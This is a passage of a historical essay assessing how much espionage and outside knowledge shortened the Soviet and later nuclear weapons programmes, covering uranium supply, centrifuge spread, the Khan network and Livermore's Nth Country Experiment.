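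Groves had secretly bought up most of the world's known uranium supply, and the CIA judged from pre-war geological surveys that the Soviets had very little. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of purified calcium a month to the Soviet Union. American factories produced only three to five tons of it a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was in making uranium metal. Analysts calculated that the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but they trusted the surveys more and concluded that the Soviets couldn't have that much ore.

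The other was Stalin. Groves thought the ruined Soviet economy could not support such a project. Gordin argues that Groves was right about what would slow the Soviets down, but did not allow for a dictator who could force the whole economy to serve the bomb at the expense of a hungry population.

The forecasters also rarely specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. Many said "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1948. So although some of these forecasts agree with Holloway's estimate of 1951 or 1952, they add little support to it.

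### The Soviet schedule

A better test of how much time espionage saved is what the Soviets were waiting for. Most of these dates come from *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), which takes them from Russian histories and documents. Shamberg was an economist who had worked in the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Government orders a laboratory to design the bomb | April 1946 |
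| First reactor starts, in Moscow | 25 December 1946 |
| Original deadline for experimental bombs | 1 September 1947 |
| Production reactor reaches full power, in the Urals | 22 June 1948 |
| Designers solve the last design problems | By January 1949 |
| Production reactor shuts down for major repairs | January to March 1949 |
| Separation plant delivers its first plutonium | February 1949 |
| Plutonium parts for the first bomb are ready | Early August 1949 |
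| Test of the copied American design | 29 August 1949 |
| Test of the Soviets' own design | 1951 |

The Soviets had solved the bomb's design about seven months before they had the plutonium for it, and they tested the bomb within a month of finishing the plutonium parts. At the end of the project, then, the test date depended on plutonium production rather than design.

This may overstate how much time the designers had to spare. They spent January to August 1949 on a large programme of tests, some of which they might have needed anyway. The government had also set them a deadline of 1 March 1949 the year before. If they had known the plutonium would be late, they could have taken longer over the design without delaying anything.

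The United States took about 31 and a half months to get from its first reactor, which started on 2 December 1942, to its first test on 16 July 1945. The Soviets took 32 months over the same stage. In June 1947, CIA analysts used the American pace to estimate when the Soviets could have a bomb. They assumed that the Soviets had at most just started a small reactor, and got January 1950 as the earliest possible date. The reactor had started six months before. If the analysts had known that, the same calculation would have given them August 1949.

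Even with the stolen design, the Soviets took as long as the Americans to get from a first reactor to a test. The spies may have saved them very little time at this stage, or they may have saved a good deal while poorer industry and less uranium cost the Soviets about as much. The dates fit both explanations, but they are a reason to look for the larger savings before December 1946, when the Soviets were choosing a route and trying to get their first reactor working.

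### Uranium

In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium, Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The Manhattan Project had used rich ore from the Belgian Congo. Ord writes that the Americans and British controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, and Gordin puts their share of all known uranium at 97%. Spies told Moscow that the Allies were cornering the market but could not relieve the shortage.

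Soviet uranium mining was primitive. In April 1945 the mines had 565 workers, including builders, and miners in the Pamir mountains sent their ore out by donkey and occasionally by camel. Chirkov, the secret police colonel who ran the main mining enterprise, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin told him Kurchatov could finish a bomb in about five years if he had uranium.

The Soviets relied on captured uranium for their first reactor. In May 1945 a Soviet team that included Khariton went to Germany and found about 100 tons of uranium compounds, some of which the Germans had taken from Belgium. American troops had removed about 1,000 tons from an area that was due to become part of the Soviet zone. According to Khariton, Kurchatov said the German uranium saved them a year on the reactor. Soldiers and scientists seized it openly, so it doesn't count as espionage, but it may have saved about as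 much time as some people attribute to the stolen bomb design.

The Soviets still had to turn the uranium into very pure metal. A plant near Moscow did this between June and November 1946, with help from Nikolaus Riehl, a German chemist who had done the same work for the German project. The reactor took about 45 tons of uranium and started within weeks of the last deliveries. By August 1945 the Soviets had already worked out how to make graphite pure enough for the reactor, so in 1946 they were waiting for uranium.

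After that, supplies grew quickly, mostly from countries under Soviet control:

| Year | Soviet Central Asia (tons of uranium) | Eastern Europe (tons of uranium) |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 66 | 209 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 |

The most important new source was a large deposit in the mountains of the Soviet zone of Germany, which the Soviets recognised in 1946. Extracting uranium from poor ore took many people. Of the roughly 600,000 people in the Soviet programme in 1951, Holloway says that about 200,000 were mining in Eastern Europe and more than 100,000 were prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union. The Allied purchases probably slowed the first few years and made the bomb much more expensive. They could not have held the Soviets back for long, because uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it.

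*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the stolen implosion design also undermined the Allies' attempt to control uranium, because it let the Soviets use the poor ore they had. On this account, the ore was good enough for making plutonium, but enriching uranium from it would have been slower and more expensive.

The argument is plausible, but the shortage of ore seems to be its weaker part. By Ord's figures, the Americans needed about 10 tonnes of natural uranium for each uranium bomb, whereas their plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes to make several bombs. The main obstacle to a Soviet uranium bomb was the lack of a working enrichment plant. The Soviet diffusion plant began running in 1948, but its machines kept breaking down and hardly any enriched gas reached the final stages. Beria gave the engineers three months to fix it and hinted that they would go to prison if they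 failed. Holloway thinks the first Soviet bomb would have been a uranium one if enrichment had worked sooner, and in that case the implosion design would have saved no time on the first test.

### The decision to copy the American bomb

When the stolen plans arrived in 1945, Khariton and his colleagues were already working on their own design, and some of them did not want to give it up. Pyotr Kapitsa, the most eminent Soviet physicist, wrote to Stalin in November that the American approach was "very long and expensive" and that Soviet scientists should find their own. He had already fallen out with Beria and soon left the project.

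Kurchatov and Khariton decided to copy the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly and it had already worked. Stalin and Beria also wanted the American design, because they did not fully trust Soviet scientists to invent a bomb. Just after the 1949 Soviet test, Beria asked a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 whether the explosion had looked the same.

Shamberg reports that, according to several Russian publications, copying the American design saved a year. But it also forced the Soviet designers to slow down work on their own bomb, which weighed about half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful. They began experiments on their own design in the spring of 1948 and tested it in 1951.

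If the Soviets would have had a bomb by 1951 without the American plans, espionage saved them two years, which agrees with the lower end of Holloway's range. That date is a rough estimate, because they might have finished their own design sooner if they had not also been copying the American one. On the other hand, they would probably have taken longer without the spies' information about implosion or the experience they gained from building the copy.

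### A worked example

The estimates become easier to compare with a simple model. A country can't test a bomb until it has both the fissile material and a design, and it then needs a little time to put the bomb together:

test date = (the later of "material ready" and "design ready") + assembly time

The figures in this table are illustrative. The first row is close to what happened, and the delays in the other rows are invented. Assembly takes one month in every case.

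| Case | Material ready | Design ready | Test | Time saved by the missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. With all the stolen information | July 1949 | January 1949 | August 1949 | – |
| B. No stolen design; design takes 6 months longer | July 1949 | July 1949 | August 1949 | None |
| C. No stolen design; design takes 24 months longer | July 1949 | January 1951 | February 1951 | 18 months |
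| D. No early knowledge of the plutonium route; material takes 24 months longer | July 1951 | January 1949 | August 1951 | 24 months |
| E. Neither; both delays from C and D | July 1951 | January 1951 | August 1951 | 24 months |

In case B the spies save the designers six months of work, but the country tests its bomb on the same day as it would have without them, because the finished design has to wait for plutonium. In case C the stolen design brings the test forward, but by six months less than the work it saves. In case D early knowledge of the route brings the test forward by the full two years, because it speeds up production of the material, which was already the last thing to arrive.

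Case E shows that the time savings can't simply be added together. Losing the stolen design alone causes a delay of 18 months and losing the route alone causes one of 24, but losing both still causes a delay of only 24, because the two delays happen at the same time. So a year for the design, two years for plutonium and a year for the German uranium don't mean that the Soviets gained four years.

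Applying this to the real schedule lowers some of the estimates. If copying the American design saved a year of design work, and the designers had seven months to spare, the stolen design brought the test forward by about five months.

But a year may be too low an estimate, because of the problem with plutonium in a gun-type bomb. Soviet chemists began extracting milligrams of reactor-made plutonium in about 1947. If the designers had learned only then that they needed implosion, and had started work without the American plans, they would hardly have finished before 1950, and 1951 or 1952 seems quite possible. Even with the plans, they took almost three years from the founding of their laboratory to the finished design.

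Rhodes's estimate concerns the material. The Soviets would have learned about plutonium and natural-uranium reactors from the Smyth Report in August 1945, so knowing about them from March 1943 can't have saved more than 29 months, and probably saved less. The first Soviet reactor had to wait until late 1946 for uranium metal, so a programme that began developing its graphite in August 1945 would have had more than a year to catch up. Soviet physicists might also have thought of the plutonium route themselves, as physicists in three other countries had. But if they had started only in August 1945, they would have lost other work from the years before, such as their first experiments with tiny amounts of plutonium from a cyclotron.

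A total saving of one to two years seems to fit these dates best. Three years is possible if the designers would have been slow to develop implosion by themselves. Gordin's suggestion that espionage saved no time would be right only if they would have developed it almost as quickly without the plans, which seems unlikely.

The model also leaves out uncertainty about timing, which Gordin emphasises. It uses a single date for each step, whereas someone planning the programme in 1946 would have faced a range of possible dates. Copying a tested design made it much less likely that the first test would fail and the Soviets would have to start again. Even if copying had not changed the most likely date, it would have ruled out some of the very late ones.

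### Why a year or two might matter

American planners expected the United States to be the only country with the bomb for much longer than it was. Its arsenal was also growing quickly. According to figures that Shamberg cites, it had two bombs at the end of 1945, 13 in July 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 250 roughly a year later. If the Soviets had not tested a bomb until 1951, they would have faced a much larger American arsenal before they had any bombs of their own.

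*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the spies may also have helped bring about the Korean War. In 1948 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin refused because he was afraid the Americans would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter them. On this argument, he might have refused again if the Soviets had not yet tested a bomb, and the war might have started later or not at all.

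North Korea invaded in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. If espionage saved the Soviets more than ten months, then without it they would have had no bomb when the war began. An estimated saving of one to three years therefore fits the argument. If espionage saved only the five months gained by copying the design, the Soviets would still have tested a bomb by early 1950, and the argument would mostly fail.

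It is harder to show that the bomb changed Stalin's mind. The Soviet Union had almost no nuclear deterrent in June 1950. Khariton suggested to Higgins that a shortage of plutonium left the country with no bombs between the tests of 1949 and 1951. Shamberg writes that the design laboratory produced some in 1950 but took them apart and stored them, and that the armed forces never received them. Stalin could still have hoped that the Americans would be cautious, since they knew about the 1949 test but not how few bombs he had.

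Gordin also finds that Stalin did not think nuclear weapons had much strategic importance, although he understood how important the Americans thought they were. The communists had also won the civil war in China in 1949, which gave North Korea a powerful ally next door and could have made Stalin bolder by itself. The essay says only that the bomb was part of Stalin's reason for agreeing, and nobody can tell whether he would have refused Kim without it. The Americans intervened anyway, so if Stalin was counting on the bomb to keep them out, he was wrong.

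## Later programmes with and without outside knowledge

The ten countries in the table below set out after the Second World War to build an atomic bomb, or at least to gain the ability to build one. The outside knowledge they received ranged from years of work at Los Alamos to drawings bought on the black market. An asterisk marks a date that historians dispute, often because a government decided in stages or never admitted the decision.

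| Country | Serious commitment | First test or weapon | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | January 1947 | Test, October 1952 | Own wartime participants |
| France | December 1954* | Test, February 1960 | Own participants in the wartime project in Canada; little else known |
| China | January 1955 | Test, October 1964 | Open Soviet assistance until 1960 |
| Israel | About 1957* | Weapon, about 1967* | Open French assistance (a reactor and a plutonium plant) |
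| India | 1964* | Test, May 1974 | Open Canadian and American assistance, given for peaceful use |
| South Africa | 1974* | Weapon, about 1979* | Open assistance with early research; later help disputed |
| Pakistan | January 1972 | Weapon, mid-1980s*; test, May 1998 | Theft from the Netherlands; purchases in Europe; reported Chinese help |
| Iraq | 1981* | None by the 1991 war | Purchases; hired German engineers |
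| Libya | 1970s* | None; gave up in December 2003 | Purchases, including weapon documents |
| North Korea | About 1980* | Test, October 2006 | Open Soviet training; published reactor designs; Pakistani centrifuges later |

None of the ten programmes worked entirely without outside knowledge, so there is no comparison group. The countries with the most help were not the fastest. France had little help and took about five years, while China had a great deal and took nearly ten years. But France was richer, and it was already building reactors that could make plutonium when its government began to discuss a bomb seriously.

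### Britain after 1946

In August 1946 Congress passed a law meant to protect American nuclear secrets, which ended nuclear cooperation with Britain. The law could keep new American results from the British, but about two dozen British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and remembered their work there. One of them, William Penney, led the design of the British bomb. Another, Fuchs, advised Penney's team while he was still an undiscovered Soviet spy.

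These men knew much less about making plutonium, because Groves had kept nearly all the British away from Hanford. So British engineers had to design their own production reactors, the first of which started in October 1950. The plutonium arrived in early 1952, and Britain tested its bomb that October, aboard a ship off north-western Australia.

Britain, which had people from Los Alamos, took five years and nine months from the decision to build a bomb to the first test. The Soviet Union, which had stolen documents, took four years from the founding of Stalin's special committee to its first test. The difference does not show that documents are worth more than people, because Stalin gave his project far more labour than post-war Britain could spare. The starting dates are also debatable, since British ministers had approved a reactor for making plutonium in December 1945 and Soviet physicists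 had been at work since 1943.

Britain, like the Soviet Union, had to wait for plutonium, so the Los Alamos veterans' knowledge may have saved it more work than time. It probably saved some time, but nobody can say how much.

### China and the Soviet Union

Mao Zedong's government decided to build a bomb in January 1955. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised to send China a sample bomb and technical documents. Soviet engineers also helped plan a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou, in north-western China, and supplied equipment for it.

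Soviet leaders then changed their minds. *The Soviet Union and Nuclear Proliferation* dates the strict Soviet policy on nuclear exports from 1958. In June 1959 Moscow told the Chinese that it would not send the sample bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it withdrew its experts, who took many of their drawings home. The Chinese finished the Lanzhou plant themselves, made their first weapon-grade uranium there in January 1964 and tested a bomb that October.

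The Soviet Union had mostly helped China with the factories, which had been the expensive part of the Manhattan Project. The Chinese had to design the bomb largely by themselves, and did so within about four years of the Soviet experts leaving. Soviet designers had lectured to them in 1958, though, and several of their leading physicists had trained in America or Europe.

The Americans underestimated how far this help had taken China. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes a December 1959 memorandum by the director of classification at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. He wrote that China would not have gaseous diffusion technology "for many years to come". Less than five years later, China tested a bomb made with uranium from a diffusion plant. American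 secrecy could not have prevented this, because another country that knew the process had chosen to share it.

### How the centrifuge became public

The same memorandum was mainly about gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The Manhattan Project gave up on them in 1944. Wellerstein (2012) writes in *Zippe's Centrifuges* that the project had left the method to a single laboratory, run by Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia, which never got its machines to run reliably. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled too early on a basic design and then only adjusted the details.

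Austrian and German scientists whom the Soviet Union had captured at the end of the war found the solution. Starting from the failed American design, they and their Soviet colleagues had a reliable centrifuge by 1953. Their changes were clever but fairly simple, and Wellerstein quotes the physicist R. Scott Kemp's finding that engineers had invented most of the solutions by around 1900. So for about ten years nobody had known how to build a reliable centrifuge, even though nobody was keeping the method secret.

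The Soviet Union released the prisoners in 1956, and they went home knowing the design from memory. Kemp describes what followed in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a collection on nuclear proliferation. During 1957, American intelligence officers questioned one of the former prisoners, West Germany hired two of them, and Dutch engineers learned the basic ideas from one in a long conversation at a conference. In 1958 the AEC paid Gernot Zippe, an Austrian former prisoner, to build the Soviet machine again in Virginia.

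The American government then published Zippe's reports, although it treated its own centrifuge research as secret. Officials doubted that the Soviet design would prove useful, and they found it awkward to classify a foreigner's work. In 1960 they realised their mistake and asked friendly governments to keep centrifuge research secret. The governments agreed, but the reports were already circulating. Centrifuge programmes began in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil between 1960 and 1979, and Kemp finds that almost all of them based their research on Zippe's reports.

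Some of these countries might have started anyway, because they wanted to make their own reactor fuel instead of buying it from the Americans. But the reports evidently gave them a design that worked. In the 1930s, by contrast, people building cyclotrons often couldn't get them to work without hiring somebody from Berkeley.

### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examined the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic one without foreign help. According to his chapter for Sokolski, seventeen of the twenty started with small, simple machines, and fourteen developed these to a level suitable for making weapons without foreign assistance. Other accounts of the study give slightly different numbers. MIT News' *3 Questions* and Nextgov's *Expert* both mention 21 programmes,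 and Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* puts the number that managed without outside help at thirteen.

The teams were very small by the standards of the Manhattan Project:

| Programme | Technical staff | Time to a working design |
|---|---|---|
| United States, from 1960 | No more than 15 | About 15 months |
| Britain, from 1960 | No more than 15 | About 15 months |
| Australia, from 1965 | 3 to 6 | Almost 6 years |
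| Average of unassisted programmes with known dates | – | 25 months, give or take 11 |

The American and British engineers had almost no previous experience with centrifuges, and their equipment was no better than what a college workshop has today. The Australian time is how long it took to get a group of linked machines working, so it is not quite comparable with the others.

A centrifuge plant takes more people to build than a prototype, but not many more. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of such a plant with the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which had some 12,000 workers and covered 44 acres. A centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, and a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it. Kemp thought that one might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

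This study uses "without foreign assistance" in a narrow sense. Programmes could still use foreign knowledge, and most had Zippe's reports. The American government also deliberately gave the technology to Britain in 1960 and later let Israeli students learn centrifuge physics from American experts. Not all of the twenty countries succeeded. Kemp counts Libya among those that "successfully acquired" centrifuges, but says in a note that its programme never worked.

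The claim about nearly any state also goes somewhat beyond the cases. Kemp names the twenty countries but not the fourteen. Removing the six best known for buying or stealing centrifuge technology (Pakistan, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and South Africa) leaves exactly fourteen. Most of those were rich industrial countries, and the only clearly poorer ones, China, India and Brazil, all had sizeable scientific establishments. Kemp would answer that machine tools, computers and published research have improved a great deal since the 1960s. That is true, but it only supports a claim about what poorer countries could do, without showing that they have done it.

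In 1964 Union Carbide, which ran enrichment plants for the AEC, estimated how long various countries would need to build a centrifuge plant with and without some technical knowledge of American work, according to the National Security Archive. An industrial country would need eight years, or five with that knowledge. A country with limited industry would need nine years, or about seven with it. A non-industrial country could not build one without foreign advisers and imported equipment.

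These figures imply that keeping American work secret could delay a rival by two or three years, about as much time as most people think espionage saved the Soviet Union. The figures may be too high, since Union Carbide's own small team had mastered the centrifuge in 15 months, though it could draw on Zippe's work and did not have to build a full plant. Anybody could read Zippe's reports by 1964, so it was too late for secrecy to cause much of the delay it might have caused earlier.

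In the 1940s, a rival with all the American documents still needed a vast industry. Once cheap centrifuges let a small workshop do the job, knowledge made up much more of what a state lacked. Keeping the method secret would therefore have been more valuable than before, but the American government had just published it. Controls may still do some good. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), notes that Kemp does not want to abolish them, because they force states to solve their own engineering problems and make the best centrifuges harder to build.

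### Pakistan and the Khan network

In January 1972, soon after losing a war with India, Pakistan's government decided to seek a bomb. India's nuclear test in 1974 made the effort more urgent. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was then working in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. He copied centrifuge designs and information about suppliers, and took them to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan used them to build the plant that enriched the uranium for its first bomb.

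Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the centrifuge design Khan stole slowed Pakistan down. Urenco had already abandoned the design, and Khan's plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistani engineers also dropped their own plans for a simple machine in favour of this much more complicated one. Citing Kemp, Montgomery says that Pakistan took six years to get its design working, while simple home-grown designs took an average of two.

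Kemp's chapter adds that the engineers had to make so many compromises that the finished machine performed worse than those independent programmes usually built. He relies on statements by the programme's former head and its chief scientist. Both had first-hand knowledge of the project, but after struggling with somebody else's drawings, they may have been a little too confident that they would have done better alone.

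The comparison of six years with two is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the programmes behind the average were in countries with much better industry than Pakistan's, and Pakistan might have taken longer than two years over a simple machine as well. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a conference abstract, argues, contrary to Kemp, that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not have made centrifuges by themselves and therefore turned to illicit buying abroad. Buying abroad doesn't prove that they had to. But Khan's list of suppliers may well have been worth more to Pakistan than his drawings, because buyers could use it to find parts and materials that the country could not yet make.

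The Soviet Union did much better with stolen plans because the bomb it copied had already worked. Khan took a design that its owners had abandoned, and his colleagues had no quick way to find out why.

Pakistan probably had a usable weapon by the mid-1980s but did not conduct a full test until 1998, two weeks after India's second series. It waited for political reasons, so the test date is poor evidence of how much the theft helped.

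Khan later sold centrifuge designs and parts to other countries. According to Wood, Glaser and Kemp's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008), Iran bought some, and Iraq declined an offer because it suspected a trap. North Korea seems to have traded missile technology for centrifuge technology. Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program* repeats Khan's story that the Pakistani prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, took discs of centrifuge data to the missile negotiations.

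North Korea made better use of the technology than Khan's other customers. It chose the better of the two Pakistani designs, and Montgomery thinks it was making the parts itself by about 2009. But its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not bring that test forward, just as stolen information about enrichment did not bring forward the Soviet test of 1949.

### Libya

Libya tried to buy nearly everything for its programme. From the mid-1990s it bought centrifuges and parts from Khan's network, eventually ordering parts for about 10,000 centrifuges. In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also gave it drawings and instructions for a nuclear weapon, apparently of Chinese origin. By the time Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, it had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges and had enriched no useful amount of uranium. Libyan officials told inspectors that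 they had done nothing with the weapon documents.

Khan blamed his customers, saying that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". As the seller, he had an interest in blaming them rather than his goods. Some of the parts he sold were used or broken, and the main design was the one that had given Pakistan so much trouble.

Still, Libya had made no progress before it met Khan. Kemp generally thinks centrifuges are easy, but he makes an exception for Libya. He told MIT News that the country's political and bureaucratic institutions seem to have held it back, and that Iraq's possibly did the same. Montgomery adds that Libya may have wanted the programme partly to bargain with. If so, its leaders had less reason to make the programme work, and the case is weaker evidence that documents are useless to a country without engineers.

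The kind of help also mattered. Kemp judged that only South Africa and Iraq received foreign centrifuge help that was sound and early enough to speed up their programmes, and in both cases it came from experienced German engineers. An engineer on the spot could explain drawings and correct mistakes, which was not possible with Khan's incomplete documents.

### What the comparison cannot separate

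Montgomery points out that countries that seek outside help are often the least able to use it. Because weak programmes received a lot of help, a simple comparison will make it look useless or even harmful. Political scientists have tried to correct for this with regressions on larger sets of countries, but the problem cannot be solved in a table of ten.

The effect of commitment is just as hard to separate from that of outside knowledge, because a government that badly wants a bomb will also tend to spend more on factories, hire better people and look harder for secrets. Sweden and Australia built centrifuges but no bomb, and they clearly did not stop for lack of information. Japan and West Germany had the industry to go much further than they did.

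*The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* reports that every dedicated weapons project launched before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since then, only three had succeeded when the article appeared. If a shortage of technical knowledge had been the main obstacle, the later projects should have done better, since they had much more to read. Poor management is one possible explanation for the lower success rate, and it fits Libya well. But the later projects also faced tighter export controls and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor.

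Finally, every country in the table knew from the start that a bomb could work, and all of them could read the Smyth Report. We can't tell from the later programmes how much that knowledge helped, because none of them had to do without it.

### Hiding the programme itself

A state can also keep its whole programme secret so that other governments do not try to stop it. Iraq partly managed this. After Israel bombed its French-built reactor in 1981, foreign governments suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb, but they missed most of what it was doing. It spent heavily on electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method that the United States had used during the Second World War and had long since declassified. In 1987 it also began a secret centrifuge programme, which made little progress until several disaffected German engineers came to help, according to Wood and colleagues. The Iraqis tested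 their first good centrifuge shortly before the Gulf War began in January 1991. Outsiders learned the extent of the work only from inspections after Iraq's defeat.

South Africa kept its weapons more secret than its ability to make them. In 1970 it announced that it had its own enrichment process. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a test site South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari Desert, and pressure from both superpowers made it abandon the test. It then built six bombs and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk admitted in March 1993 that they had existed. Other governments had long suspected this, but their suspicion did not stop South Africa from building the bombs.

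Kemp's chapter suggests that this pattern is common. Other countries detected most nuclear weapons programmes early but missed most centrifuge programmes, because a centrifuge plant uses little electricity and can look like any other factory. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the Americans did not find out for some 34 years, although they were watching Soviet nuclear work closely. After China's test in 1964, American intelligence analysts wrote with conviction that China had no centrifuge technology, but Chinese engineers were already working on their second generation of machines. This record includes only programmes that eventually came to light, so the true rate of detection may be lower.

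Buying knowledge abroad made a programme easier to find. American and British intelligence had infiltrated Khan's network and knew by 2000 that it was supplying Libya. In October 2003 they had the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, diverted and searched. Khan's customers used many of the same parts, which helped investigators recognise other shipments and, Montgomery writes, helped saboteurs damage Iran's centrifuges. Libya's programme had still gone undetected for about 16 years. An American commission reported in 2005 that a "disproportionately large volume" of the intelligence on the programme concerned purchases, and that the United States knew little or nothing about the work inside Libya.

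## The Nth Country Experiment: designing a bomb from open sources

In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists to design an atomic bomb without any secret information. This was a more direct test of how much secrecy about bomb design mattered, which is hard to tell from the history of a national programme because every country also had to find the money and make the fissile material.

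After France became the fourth country to test a bomb, in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning however many might follow. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified documents on the experiment that January, attributes it to Livermore officials and says their reasons are still unclear. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) instead credits Pentagon officials with launching it. But Livermore worked for the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, as Burr (2003) pointed out in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* after a newspaper called the experiment an Army project.

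### The rules

The laboratory wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified information, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The rules required a "militarily significant" explosion but did not specify its size, only that a few of the bombs had to be enough to affect a small nation's foreign relations.

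Livermore began with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson from Berkeley and David Pipkorn from Illinois. It expected them to take a year, but renewed their appointments when they needed longer. Robert Selden from Wisconsin joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report that December, after about three person-years of work, and put the design through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967.

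All three held security clearances. American law treats any nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, so they needed clearances to read their own work. They still had to avoid all other classified information. A committee of laboratory staff oversaw them and communicated with them only in writing. James Frank, the veteran Livermore designer who edited the final report, later explained that this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", which could have revealed that an idea was bad.

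The isolation was probably imperfect, since the team spent three years inside a weapons laboratory. An appendix to the report discusses "possible security leak[s]" that the physicists noticed at the laboratory and in published work. Government reviewers blacked out the details, so outsiders can't judge how much any leaks helped.

The team also made its task harder than necessary. The imaginary country's treasury ruled that it could afford only one fissile material, and the physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb. They acknowledged that they could have finished a uranium gun bomb much sooner, but they expected implosion to be more useful in the long run and found it a more appealing problem. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem.

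### Would the bomb have worked?

Nobody built the bomb, so we rely on the laboratory's own assessment of whether the design would have worked. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank took him and Selden aside after their last presentation at Livermore and told them their bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. This assessment is the basis for the popular version of the story, given in the introduction to *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003), that three postdocs with no nuclear knowledge "could design a working atom bomb".

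Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thought it close to misleading to cite the experiment as evidence that nuclear weapons are easy to design. The passages of the report that should settle the question are blacked out, and what remains of Eby and Germain's critique is unflattering. Livermore's own calculations, made with computer programs the team did not have, differed from two of the team's numbers, and the reviewers called the team's confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". Wellerstein guessed that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most.

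The documents released in 2025 answer part of this objection. After the experiment, Dobson and Selden toured government agencies, presenting their results in the style of a television news broadcast. Frank introduced the briefing by saying that only two facts about the experiment were not secret, and that one of them was its success. A State Department notice for one of these briefings describes "a workable nuclear weapons design". The department was presumably repeating what Livermore had told it, but we no longer have to rely on Dobson's memory of a conversation for the verdict.

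Neither document gives the yield or defines success. Frank and the reviewers could both have been right, because a bomb can miss its predicted yield by a wide margin and still be militarily significant. The design would probably have worked, though perhaps not as its designers expected.

Wellerstein also thinks that, since the Manhattan Project, the hardest part of designing a bomb has been gaining confidence that it will work. Dobson and Selden believed that their design needed no test, but they learned whether Livermore agreed only when Frank told them. A real Nth country would have nobody to tell it, so it would have to test the bomb or take the risk. The Soviet designers copied a bomb that had already exploded, so the plans from Los Alamos gave them confidence that they could not have got from open sources.

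### What one team can show

The experiment's single success is enough to show that, by the mid-1960s, secrecy about design could not by itself have stopped a state with good physicists from designing an atomic bomb. It is much weaker evidence of how often such teams would succeed or how long secrecy delayed them.

The experiment had only one team and no comparison group. Comparing it with a second team that started with the classified American designs would have given some idea of how much time secrecy was worth. Without that comparison, the experiment shows only that stolen documents could have saved this team at most the three years it spent on the design. They would probably have saved a real country less, because it would have been building a reactor during those years anyway. The three-year limit covers only work on paper. Documents might also save time in the workshop, although the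 Soviet Union had the American plans in 1945 and still took four years to test a bomb, partly because it had to wait for plutonium.

The costs in the report also suggest that design was a small part of the problem. C. R. Henry, who wrote the appendix on facilities, called plutonium production "the major expense". A reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff, which is far more than the salaries of three physicists.

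The team knew that a bomb was possible. Its members listed this as one of their advantages over wartime Los Alamos, along with the large technical literature published since 1945. Burr notes that even Groves, who wanted to protect the industrial details, testified in 1945 that the world's physicists learned more from the fact that "the thing went off" than they could have from anything else. The experiment was still valid for the problem Livermore was studying, because every later country would know the same thing. But the result can't be applied to Germany in 1942 or the Soviet Union in 1943.

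The three physicists were also better than average. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. He said that Livermore was strict in hiring physicists and stricter still with postdocs, and that these three were "in the top quartile of US Ph.D. physicists". This is a weaker objection than it sounds, since a state that wanted a bomb would also pick its best people, and the top quarter is not a tiny group.

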